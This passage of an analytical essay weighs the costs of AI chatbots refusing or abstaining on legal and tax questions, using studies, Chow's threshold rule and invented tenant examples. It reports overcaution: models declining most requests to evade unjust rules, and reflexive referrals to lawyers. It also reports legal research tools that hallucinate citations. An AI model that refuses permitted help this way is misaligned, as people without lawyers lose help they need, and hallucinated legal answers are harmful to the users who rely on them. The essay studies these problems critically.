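| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
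| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

The added sentence doesn't make a paragraph harder to summarize, so uncertainty about the task can't easily explain Llama's jump from 19% to 69%. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that such texts already resemble what safety training teaches a model to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority can make the model refuse them, but they did not test this explanation. The differences between models are so large that a court could avoid most of the problem by choosing another model of the same size.

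### Requests to get around a rule

Some refusals also come from training models not to help people break rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help evading a rule, including 83 about rules set by landlords. In most cases the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied, or had a justified exception. The rest were controls in which the rule deserved to be obeyed. The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families and used another model to classify the responses.

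The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about rules that did not deserve compliance. Many of these requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, which may explain some of the refusals. The models also declined 59.6% of the requests that did not call for dangerous knowledge. They helped with 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent.

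In 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, the response discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but many of these responses still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is largely disconnected from the models' ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, because their human reviewers found such discussion less often than the judging model did. Greater willingness to help did not mean better judgment. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the bad-rule requests but also with 33.5% of the controls. No GPT-5.4 configuration helped with more than 10.8% of the bad-rule requests.

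The 75.4% figure is weaker evidence about ordinary legal advice than it may seem, because the researchers deliberately excluded requests for lawful remedies, such as help with a complaint, and counted a response as declining if it offered only sympathy or a legal alternative. A tenant who wants to keep a dog despite an unfair ban in the lease might be better served by the legal alternative. The Florida tenant has a defense under the statute, so using it doesn't evade a rule. The danger is that the model treats a request to resist an eviction as a request to break the rules.

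### Research tools sold to lawyers

Legal research companies try to reduce errors by having the model search a database of legal documents and write its answer from what it finds. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study of three such tools, put 202 questions to each between March and May. The questions covered legal doctrine, differences between jurisdictions, simple facts about cases, and mistaken assumptions about the law. Legal experts graded the answers by hand.

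A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. The "incomplete" group combines refusals with correct answers that cited no source, so its size overstates how often the tools refused.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
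| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI shows that frequent abstention doesn't guarantee reliable answers. It hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but it gave far fewer complete answers. Close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* traces the many incomplete responses to the tool's narrow library, which held practice guides written by the company's lawyers instead of cases and statutes. An incomplete response caused by a gap in the library is little evidence that the legal question is hard.

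The tools were most accurate on questions that rested on a mistaken assumption about the law. This is mildly reassuring, because Lou and Shin worry that a model will build its answer on a self-represented person's mistaken premise. But there were only 22 such questions, and they were the only ones for which the graders also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

These results are now dated, since LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys later evaluations and finds that they appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each cover particular tools at one point in time. Meanwhile, vendors have extended their claims. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), LexisNexis promotes AI surveys of the law in all fifty states as taking minutes instead of weeks. Errors still reach the courts. Demir reports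 that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Checking the facts before answering

A model can also miss a problem in the user's account that it would have found if asked to look. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Solving Versus Verifying*, using 91 American income tax cases with known answers. From these they made 78 versions with a necessary number removed and 108 with a contradiction added. In one contradictory case, a married couple "file jointly" in one sentence and "file separately" in another. Six models had to return the tax due, or a blank if the facts did not settle it.

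The models often left the answer blank when a number was missing, but when the facts conflicted, the four models that were most accurate on the original cases left it blank at most 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, these four gave the answer to the original case with no sign of a problem.

In a separate call, the researchers then asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent. If a model reported a contradiction, the system withheld its answer.

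| Model | Abstained, missing fact | Abstained, contradiction | Abstained, contradiction, with check | Accuracy lost on original cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 points |
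| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 points |

With the check, all six models abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases and lost at most 5.1 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seem to lose no accuracy partly because they had already answered the wrongly flagged cases incorrectly. Asking for the answer three times and abstaining when the results differed caught only 11% to 35% of contradictions for the four accurate models.

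The check works because it ignores most of what the models report. On the original, solvable cases, they flagged a missing fact 80% of the time, often citing details such as age or itemized deductions. Sadowski and Chudziak made the system act only on reported contradictions. If it had also abstained whenever a model flagged a missing fact, it would have turned away most of the people it could have helped.

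The check was also weaker where the contradiction depended on a legal test. The four accurate models flagged about 95% or more of the conflicts over filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those over the number of dependents. A child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions, so "has a child" and "no dependents" can both be true. Similarly, a tenant's statements that the rent is unpaid and that nothing is owed can both be true if the law allows a deduction for repairs.

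### Training a model to say what is missing

When a question leaves out a necessary fact, a model can keep the conversation going by naming what is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to do this in *Abstain-R1*. They first gave it 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses to a question and training favors those that score higher. About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable.

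On answerable questions, the model scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for "I don't know." On unanswerable questions, it scored 0 for attempting an answer, 0.3 for saying "I don't know," and 1 if it also correctly explained what was missing, as judged by another language model.

These points set a threshold of their own. Suppose the model puts the chance that a fact is missing at u, and the chance that it would otherwise answer correctly at a. If it can name the missing fact, abstaining earns more on average when:

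u > (1 + a) ÷ (2 + a)

The threshold ranges from one half, for a model that cannot answer correctly, to two thirds, for a model that is certain to. On an answerable question, a wrong guess scores higher than "I don't know", so the scheme never rewards abstaining merely because the question is hard. It would therefore teach a model to ask the tenant which state the case is in, but not to abstain on an unsettled point of law.

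On a test of about 2,900 questions drawn largely from AbstentionBench's datasets, the trained model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before training. It correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52.2% and correctly explained the problem in 46.5%. On a test not used in training, the trained model's abstention on unanswerable questions rose less, from 30.0% to 40.1%.

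Abstain-R1 also answered "I don't know" to 20.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the 18.8% before training. A version trained without any unanswerable questions did so 0.5% of the time and got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1, but it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions. When trained without the penalty for needless abstention, the model answered "I don't know" to 36.2% of the answerable questions. A provider that sets the size of this penalty is therefore deciding how many people with answerable questions will go without an answer.

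## What a refusal costs and who pays under each threshold

How heavily to penalize needless abstentions depends on what they cost compared with errors. A rule C. K. Chow published in 1970 gives the best threshold for anyone who can assign a cost to each. But errors and refusals cost a tenant and a provider different amounts, so the rule gives each of them a different threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E, and an abstention costs A. If the system is well calibrated and its confidence is p, its answer will be wrong with probability 1 − p. Answering therefore costs (1 − p) × E on average, while abstaining costs A every time. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when:

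(1 − p) × E ≤ A

Dividing both sides by E and rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − (A ÷ E)

The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the cost of an error. If an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer when it is at least 80% confident. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the confidence estimate doesn't have to be exact. At this threshold, estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) spells out the rule's assumption that abstaining costs more than a correct answer and less than an error. If abstaining cost more than an error, the threshold would fall below zero and the system should always answer.

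A more general version allows for a correct answer that is worth something. In Ravikumar (2026), *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the formula is:

Threshold = (value of abstaining − value of an error) ÷ (value of a correct answer − value of an error)

The penalty formula that Wang and colleagues tested is the special case in which a correct answer is worth 1 point and an abstention is worth 0. Ravikumar argues that no single threshold fits creative writing, medical questions and legal advice, because a wrong answer does very different amounts of harm in each.

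In practice, p is the weak point. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates from data, and a chatbot's scores always are. An overconfident system will answer questions that it should decline under the rule. Moon found that models barely respond to a threshold given in the prompt, so the provider also needs separate software to apply it.

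### The tenant's threshold and the provider's

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the Florida tenant asks whether the defective notice is a defense, and a wrong answer would cost the tenant $4,000. If the chatbot refuses, a tenant who can afford a lawyer pays $300 for advice. A tenant who can't afford one looks for an answer alone or gives up, and loses $1,600 on average. The provider spends an average of $500 on legal defense per error and loses $5 in business per refusal.

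| Who bears the cost | Cost of an error | Cost of a refusal | Answer at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who can afford a lawyer | $4,000 | $300 | 92.5% |
| Tenant who cannot | $4,000 | $1,600 | 60% |
| Provider | $500 | $5 | 99% |
| Provider and tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, together | $4,500 | $1,605 | 64.3% |

The provider has the least at stake but the strictest threshold, because a refusal costs it only 1% as much as an error.

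Now suppose the system is 80% confident. Answering would cost the provider $100 on average and refusing costs it $5, so the provider saves $95 when the system refuses. For the tenant without a lawyer, an answer would have cost $800 on average and the refusal costs $1,600, so the provider's choice leaves this tenant $800 worse off. The tenant who can afford a lawyer is better off with the refusal, because this tenant pays $300 instead of facing an average loss of $800.

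All three would prefer a refusal below 60% confidence and an answer above 99%. Between those levels, at least one disagrees with the others, and the provider decides because it sets the policy. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the loss when a decision falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In dollars, the loss is the cost of an error times the gap between the confidence and the threshold. The tenant without a lawyer therefore loses the most when confidence is just below the provider's cutoff. At 98% confidence, a refusal saves the provider $5 and costs this tenant $1,520.

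The $1,600 could represent a 40% chance that the tenant, acting alone, makes a $4,000 mistake. The 60% threshold is then the tenant's chance of getting it right alone, because a free answer is worth having whenever it is more likely to be right than what the person would otherwise do. The $300 figure assumes the lawyer is always right. If the lawyer were wrong 5% of the time, a refusal would cost the first tenant $500, including a $200 expected loss from mistakes, and the threshold would fall to 87.5%.

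Mathematically, the threshold can differ from person to person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case. To use it here, the provider would have to find out whether the tenant could afford a lawyer, perhaps by asking.

### Ten tenants and three policies

The same costs apply to the ten-question example, where declining to answer three questions cut errors from three to one. The table gives the total cost of each policy, first if all ten tenants can afford a lawyer and then if none can.

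| Policy | Ten tenants who can afford a lawyer | Ten tenants who cannot | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1,500 |
| Decline three | $4,900 | $8,800 | $515 |
| Decline all ten | $3,000 | $16,000 | $50 |

Declining every question does the least harm to the provider and to tenants with lawyers, but the most harm to tenants without them. Ravikumar explains this pattern by pointing out that a system beats one that never answers only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold. The system that declines three questions gets six of the other seven right, or 86%, which is above the 60% threshold but below the 92.5% and 99% thresholds.

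For tenants without lawyers, declining three of the ten questions leads to a smaller total loss than answering them all, but it leaves one tenant worse off. The three who are turned away lose $1,600 each. If the system had answered them, two would have lost $4,000 each and the third would have lost nothing.

The provider's figures leave out any benefit from answering, such as keeping a subscriber. If a correct answer were worth $50 to the provider, the general formula would lower its threshold from 99% to 90%, and the provider would still refuse at 80% confidence.

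Charging the provider for errors but not for refusals would make the conflict worse. If it had to pay the tenant's $4,000 as well as its own $500, but still lost only $5 per refusal, its threshold would rise to 99.9%. If its error cost stayed at $500, each refusal would have to cost it about $178 for the joint threshold of 64.3% to be in its own interest. This calculation does not show how far the law creates such costs.

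### A tax study with a price on abstention

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used penalties from American tax law to estimate these costs. They tested language models on 100 synthetic cases, in which the models had to calculate the federal income tax a person owed, correct to the nearest dollar. The cases relied on nine sections of the tax code, edited to remove ambiguity.

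The researchers charged for each outcome as follows:

- If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the full overstatement.
- If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount owed, the cost was a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing.
- If it abstained, the cost was $270, a government estimate of what the average American spent on filing taxes.

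The average over the 100 cases is a break-even price, the least a provider could charge each customer if it paid for its own errors and hired an expert whenever the system abstained. It excludes the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question.

In the simplest method, the model read the statutes and the facts and calculated the tax directly. In another, it translated the facts into a program in the logic language Prolog, and separate software ran the program. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system abstained. The best versions of this method, and all those in the table, also had a human translation of the statutes into Prolog and five similar solved cases as examples. Some versions made two attempts and abstained unless the answers matched.

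| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-4.1, direct calculation and program must match | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| GPT-4.1, one program | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two programs must match | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-5, one program | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
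| GPT-5, two programs must match | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

The system that made no errors abstained on more than half the cases, so it cost nine times as much as the cheapest system, which made nine errors. Avoiding every error was not worth the extra cost here, because those nine errors cost only $228 in total, or about $25 each.

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. GPT-4.1 with one program made one error fewer than GPT-5, but its eight errors cost about $23,400. GPT-5's direct calculations were right 76% of the time, yet they cost more than abstaining on every case. Their average error cost $1,246, so the threshold under Chow's rule is about 78%, just above the system's accuracy. These averages are imprecise because they depend heavily on a few large errors. The 90% margin on the $299.11 figure is plus or minus about $288.

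Requiring two matching programs lowered costs for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5. For GPT-4.1, it added nine abstentions, which cost $2,430, but cut the cost of errors by about $23,200. For GPT-5, it added five abstentions and removed three errors, but the total cost of errors stayed at $228, probably because the removed errors were small understatements, which carry no charge.

The paper's text attributes the $15.78 result to the method that requires two matching answers, but its results table lists $29.28 for that method. The table must be right, because the method's ten abstentions alone would cost $27 per case. The $15.78 is the result for GPT-5 with a single program.

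Abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78. Who pays depends on whether the system defers or refuses. Under the deferral that Jurayj and colleagues describe, each of the 100 customers pays $15.78 and gets a completed return. If the provider instead offered the system for free and refused the five cases on which it abstains, the average would still be $15.78, but 86 people would pay nothing, nine would share the $228 cost of the errors, and five would pay $270 each.

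### What the $270 leaves out

The $270 comes from a press release by the U.S. Department of the Treasury, which reported that the average American spends "$270 and 13 hours" on filing taxes. Jurayj and colleagues describe their charge as covering personal or professional time, but the $270 covers only the money spent, not the 13 hours. In its latest instructions for filers, the IRS gives an average of 12 hours and $290.

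Counting the time Americans spend on their individual tax returns nearly doubles the cost of filing. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2025) values that time at $42.0 billion a year and puts filers' expenses at $49.8 billion. With 170.1 million returns, that is about $247 of time and $293 of expenses per return, or $540 in all.

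At $540 per abstention, always abstaining would cost far more than having GPT-5 calculate every answer directly, which would cost $299.11. The error-free system would cost $286, barely less than answering everything. The true cost of an abstention is probably between $270 and $540, because a chatbot's answer wouldn't save all 12 hours. Recordkeeping takes 5 of those hours, and a person needs the records either way.

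The charge is also the same for every user, while actual spending varies widely. The average is $160 for people without business income and $610 for those with it, according to IRS figures. *Individual Income Tax Compliance Burdens Ease for the New Filing Season*, an analysis by the taxpayers' advocacy group NTUF, reports that people earning under $25,000 spend about 11 hours and $125, while those earning $250,000 to $275,000 spend nearly 15 hours and more than $700.

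A provider that set the cost of a refusal to match this spending could refuse poorer people more often. Suppose an error costs $1,246 for everyone. Under Chow's rule, the threshold would be 90% for the person who spends $125 and 44% for the person who spends $700. At 80% confidence, only the richer person would get an answer. Errors on larger incomes probably cost more, which would narrow the gap. But people who can't afford help spend little on it, so their spending would still understate what a refusal costs them. The tenant without a lawyer spends nothing on legal fees, so a provider that counted only those fees would put this tenant's cost of refusal at zero and the threshold at 100%.

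The $270 figure also depends on an expert being available at that price, and cheap alternatives can disappear. Direct File, a free government service for filing taxes online, had more than 140,000 users in its 2024 pilot, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced that it would be permanent. The IRS later told 25 states that the service would not be available in 2026 and that it had no date for a future launch, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025). A chatbot's refusal then became more expensive for anyone who had relied on Direct File, even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

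The study may overstate the cost of some errors. It counts overpaid tax as lost, but a taxpayer who notices the mistake can amend the return. The IRS's *Updates to Estimates of Taxpayer Burden in the Instructions for Form 1040-X* puts the average cost of amending at $230, so correcting a $2,000 overpayment would usually be worthwhile. The study may also understate the cost of errors in real use, because its synthetic cases contain all the necessary facts, whereas real users leave facts out. The researchers also assume that relying on an AI system is not negligent in itself. If it were, smaller understatements of tax could bring penalties too.

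The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. The price of an abstention would then matter even more, because abstentions already make up 86% of the cheapest system's cost.

### When the loss is a home

A tax error usually costs money, and the taxpayer may be able to correct it. A tenant who loses a home to a default judgment may never get it back, whatever a court later decides about the notice. Whether a chatbot should refuse more readily when an error could do permanent harm depends on how much harm the refusal itself would do.

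*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models and took into account that some errors do more harm than others. Half of its 15,000 questions had answers, including 1,000 from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The other half came from AbstentionBench and called for abstention. Other language models compared the questions four at a time and picked those on which a failure would be most and least serious. The researchers converted these choices into an error cost for each question. When 25 people judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, their ranking broadly agreed with the models' (correlation of 0.71).

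A correct answer or a justified abstention earned 1 point. An error lost L points, where L was the cost for that question, and a needless abstention lost 2 points, whatever the question. For questions that have answers, the threshold is therefore:

(L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

A 10-point penalty for an error gives a threshold of 73%, and a 100-point penalty gives 97%. As the harm from an error grows, the threshold approaches 100%. Lei and colleagues also prove that ranking answers by confidence alone can do unlimited damage if the penalty for an error has no upper limit. A provider takes that risk when it treats an eviction question like any other question answered with the same confidence.

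The penalty for a needless abstention stays at 2 points even when the question is about losing a home. Lei and colleagues justify the fixed penalty by treating each needless abstention as one more request sent to customer support or another system, which uses up part of a limited budget. That may describe an organization's costs well, but it leaves out the harm to the tenant.

The size of the charge also affects which models score best. With a 2-point charge, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it correctly answered only 62% of the answerable questions, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini avoided more of the heavily penalized errors and declined more of the questions that it should have declined. The ranking of the 20 models changed little at charges between 0.5 and 4 points, but substantially at 16 points or more. Higher charges favored models that attempted more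 of the answerable questions.

The tenant example shows what happens when the cost of a refusal grows with the stakes. Suppose again that a lawyer charges $300 and is always right, while a tenant acting alone has a 40% chance of making the same mistake a wrong answer would cause. The table gives the threshold for three sizes of loss. All figures are invented.

| Loss if the tenant makes the mistake | Tenant who can afford a lawyer | Tenant who cannot |
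|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| $4,000 | 92.5% | 60% |
| $31,000 | 99% | 60% |

Higher stakes justify more refusals only for the tenant who can afford a lawyer. The tenant who can't could lose the home after either a refusal or a wrong answer, so higher stakes make both outcomes worse in proportion and the threshold stays at 60%. A provider that refuses eviction questions because they are serious is reasoning as if every tenant could afford a lawyer.

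An average can hide these differences. If nine errors in ten cost $1,000 and the tenth costs $31,000, the average is $4,000, as in the original example. That average is a reasonable guide for a provider, which handles thousands of questions and can set money aside for the rare disaster, but a tenant has only one case and cannot spread the loss. Some tenants would accept a higher average cost to reduce the chance of losing their home. They would prefer a stricter threshold if they have a lawyer, and otherwise whichever option makes eviction less likely, which at 80% confidence is the chatbot's answer.

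A refusal also does more harm as the deadline approaches. A tenant who could pay $300 may find a lawyer on the first of the five days, but perhaps not on the last. By then, the tenant is in much the same position as one who could never afford a lawyer, so the 60% threshold is closer to right.

Partial abstention would ease the conflict between the tenant and the provider. Once the tenant has given the state and the date of the summons, a system that has looked up the Florida statute could be more than 99% confident about the deadline and the deposit rule. It could then state both, even under the provider's threshold, and decline to predict whether the defense will succeed.

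## What people do when an AI system will not answer

The $1,600 that a refusal cost the tenant without a lawyer was an invented figure, based on a guess about what the tenant would do next. There is some evidence about what people actually do, but most of it concerns people a chatbot did help.

### Where "consult a lawyer" leads

A tenant who can't pay a lawyer will probably try legal aid. In the United States, much of the money for legal aid comes through the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress set up. Its 2021 survey found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems (Legal Services Corporation, 2022). The corporation's later appeal for funding, *LSC says $2 billion needed*, still calls that survey the most recent.

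The 92% includes problems that nobody took to a lawyer, so the rate at which legal aid organizations turn people away is a better guide to the odds for a tenant who follows the chatbot's suggestion. Organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask because they lack the resources to help them. In the ten-question example, the chatbot declined to answer three people. If all three were eligible and applied, legal aid would probably help one or two of them, and the help would have to come before their deadlines.

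Many people who can't afford a lawyer still don't qualify for legal aid. In 2026, the standard income limit is $19,950 for a person living alone and $41,250 for a family of four.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2012 act removed or limited legal aid in England and Wales for many housing, welfare, family and immigration cases. The number of offices doing legal aid work then fell substantially. A commission on access to justice used the term "advice deserts" for areas where no advice center, law center or legal aid practice offers publicly funded advice. Someone in such an area cannot follow a chatbot's suggestion to see a local legal aid lawyer.

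### Asking someone else

People seem to want to talk to a person even when the chatbot does answer. Students at Stanford Law School (2024) gave 43 people an invented eviction notice and had them ask ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat about it. When participants were asked what they would do next, the most likely step was to call or write to someone. Beginners and experienced AI users were least likely to continue the chat. The interviews took place in late 2023, with much weaker chatbots, and none of the participants was really facing that eviction. Still, if most people would look for human help anyway, a refusal that tells them to seek it adds little.

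Owens and colleagues searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI, for posts made between January 2023 and January 2026 in which someone described using an AI tool on their own legal matter. They found 153 such posts. In 77% of them, the AI had drafted something, such as a demand letter or a court filing.

Only 17.3% of the posts described checking the AI's work against another model, a legal source or a professional's opinion. In 19.6%, the user asked Reddit for comments while there was still time to act on them. The true shares could be higher, because some users may have checked without mentioning it.

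Owens and colleagues also found refusals, or other trouble with safety filters, in 19.6% of the posts. The share rose from 5.9% in 2023 to 21.9% from January 2025 to January 2026. This is weak evidence that chatbots have started to refuse more often, because the 2023 figure is one post out of 17. The later figure is about 23 posts out of 105, but it is also uncertain because two law researchers who relabeled a sample of the posts often disagreed about which risks each one described.

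The forums are an uneven source of help. Posts in the legal forums averaged 2.5 replies, compared with 38.4 in the AI forums. About two-thirds of the replies in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, but only 11% did in the AI forums. The twenty most popular posts received more than four-fifths of all replies, so a typical post got far fewer than the average. A tenant with five days left might get no useful reply in time.

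Fifteen posters had asked several models about their problem and compared the answers. When one provider's model refuses to answer, people like them may turn to another provider's model, whose answer could be worse.

Many of the posters believed that AI had helped them. Among posts that reported a clear result, good results outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. One landlord reportedly waived a fee minutes after receiving a lawyer-style letter that cited the relevant law. But people who succeed have more reason to post, and nobody verified the results. Someone who gave up after an AI refused to answer would have little to post about, so the study can't show how often that happens.

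### How users experience a refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked how people experience refusals when they turn to chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them at length. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal.

In the survey, both groups read descriptions of refusals and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. Across the two groups, the average rating was 3.49 for the short-term effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. Opinions varied widely. The researchers took the scenarios from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the averages don't measure how harmful refusals usually are.

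In the interviews, one user described telling a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilizing because he already knew he could see one. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. One person switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another came to see the refusal as a machine being cautious, but added, "I still felt like nobody could help me."

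Some of the users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing and to give referrals that suited their circumstances. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care because they considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable in a crisis.

Some of this probably applies to law. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer already knows that lawyers exist, so advice to consult one may seem just as patronizing. The user who came to accept his referral had help nearby, so a legal referral should work best for people who can reach a lawyer. A clarifying question would also suit the Florida tenant, who left out the state and the date of the summons.

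Other findings apply less well to legal questions. Several users felt rejected by a companion chatbot, but people who ask about a summons are less likely to have that kind of bond with one, although 18 of the 153 Reddit posters described getting emotional support from AI during a legal problem. The professionals' case for referral is also weaker in law. Anyone can call a crisis line, whereas legal aid has income limits and turns away about half of the eligible people who ask. Someone who takes a few weeks to see the value of a mental health referral may still benefit from it, but by then the tenant would have missed the deadline.

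### Going to court alone

Some people who can't get a lawyer write their own court papers, and a growing number seem to use AI to do it. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million U.S. federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

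To find out whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and people representing themselves, so 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. Shah and Levy think lawyers' complaints are overrepresented in the sample.

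Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes. The test combined three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. It also flagged some complaints written before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that background rate and estimated that 13.9% of the later complaints not written on a court's standard form showed signs of AI drafting.

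Neither study proves that AI caused the growth in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to federal agencies' retreat in 2025 from enforcing consumer and civil rights law, either of which could push people into court without a lawyer. The response also argues that filings were already rising in 2021, before ChatGPT. But the self-represented share of cases, the better measure here, was 11.6% in 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, and began to climb only after that. The response also wrongly describes all 1,600 sampled complaints as the work of people without lawyers.

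Almost all of the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The Florida tenant is a defendant in a state court, where the simpler rules may make AI more useful. If an AI system refuses to answer, a would-be plaintiff can decide not to sue, but a tenant whose landlord has already sued loses by doing nothing.

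The new filers don't seem to be mainly the poorest people. As self-represented filings rose, the share of these plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Cohen-Sasson also did not find a clear link between fee waivers and AI drafting.

The extra cases have ended much as earlier ones did. The table gives Shah and Levy's approximate figures for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

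| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If AI had mainly led people to file hopeless cases, dismissals would probably have risen more than they did. The share of cases that settled also rose slightly, and some of those settlements may have given the plaintiff something of value. With about twice as many cases, more people get a result they wanted even if the success rate stays the same.

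### What wrong answers cost

Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and that 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%. The complaints that looked AI-written also contained more legal citations, about 6 per thousand words instead of 4.4, so they may have looked stronger than they were. Plaintiffs' win rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the numbers were small, with 3 wins in 47 judgments for the flagged complaints and 28 in 333 for the rest.

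Filing a federal case costs $405 without a waiver. If a chatbot had refused to answer, a plaintiff might have gone to a lawyer, been told the case was hopeless and saved the fee. But people with weak cases have more trouble finding a lawyer and so have more reason to use AI. The gap in dismissals could therefore reflect the weakness of their cases rather than the help they got.

These filings also burden other people. By mid-2025, according to Shah and Levy, a self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries (such as filings, orders and hearings) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, the total per court was 158% higher. A judge, a clerk or an opponent has to deal with each entry. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over the costs Nippon incurred from one user's filings. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts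 are worried about the number, length and complexity of AI-generated filings from people without lawyers.

Lawyers account for some of the extra work, since entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers. In its response, Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented people a burden when they are using the one resource they can afford. The extra paperwork is real whoever is to blame, but so far it hasn't made cases take longer.

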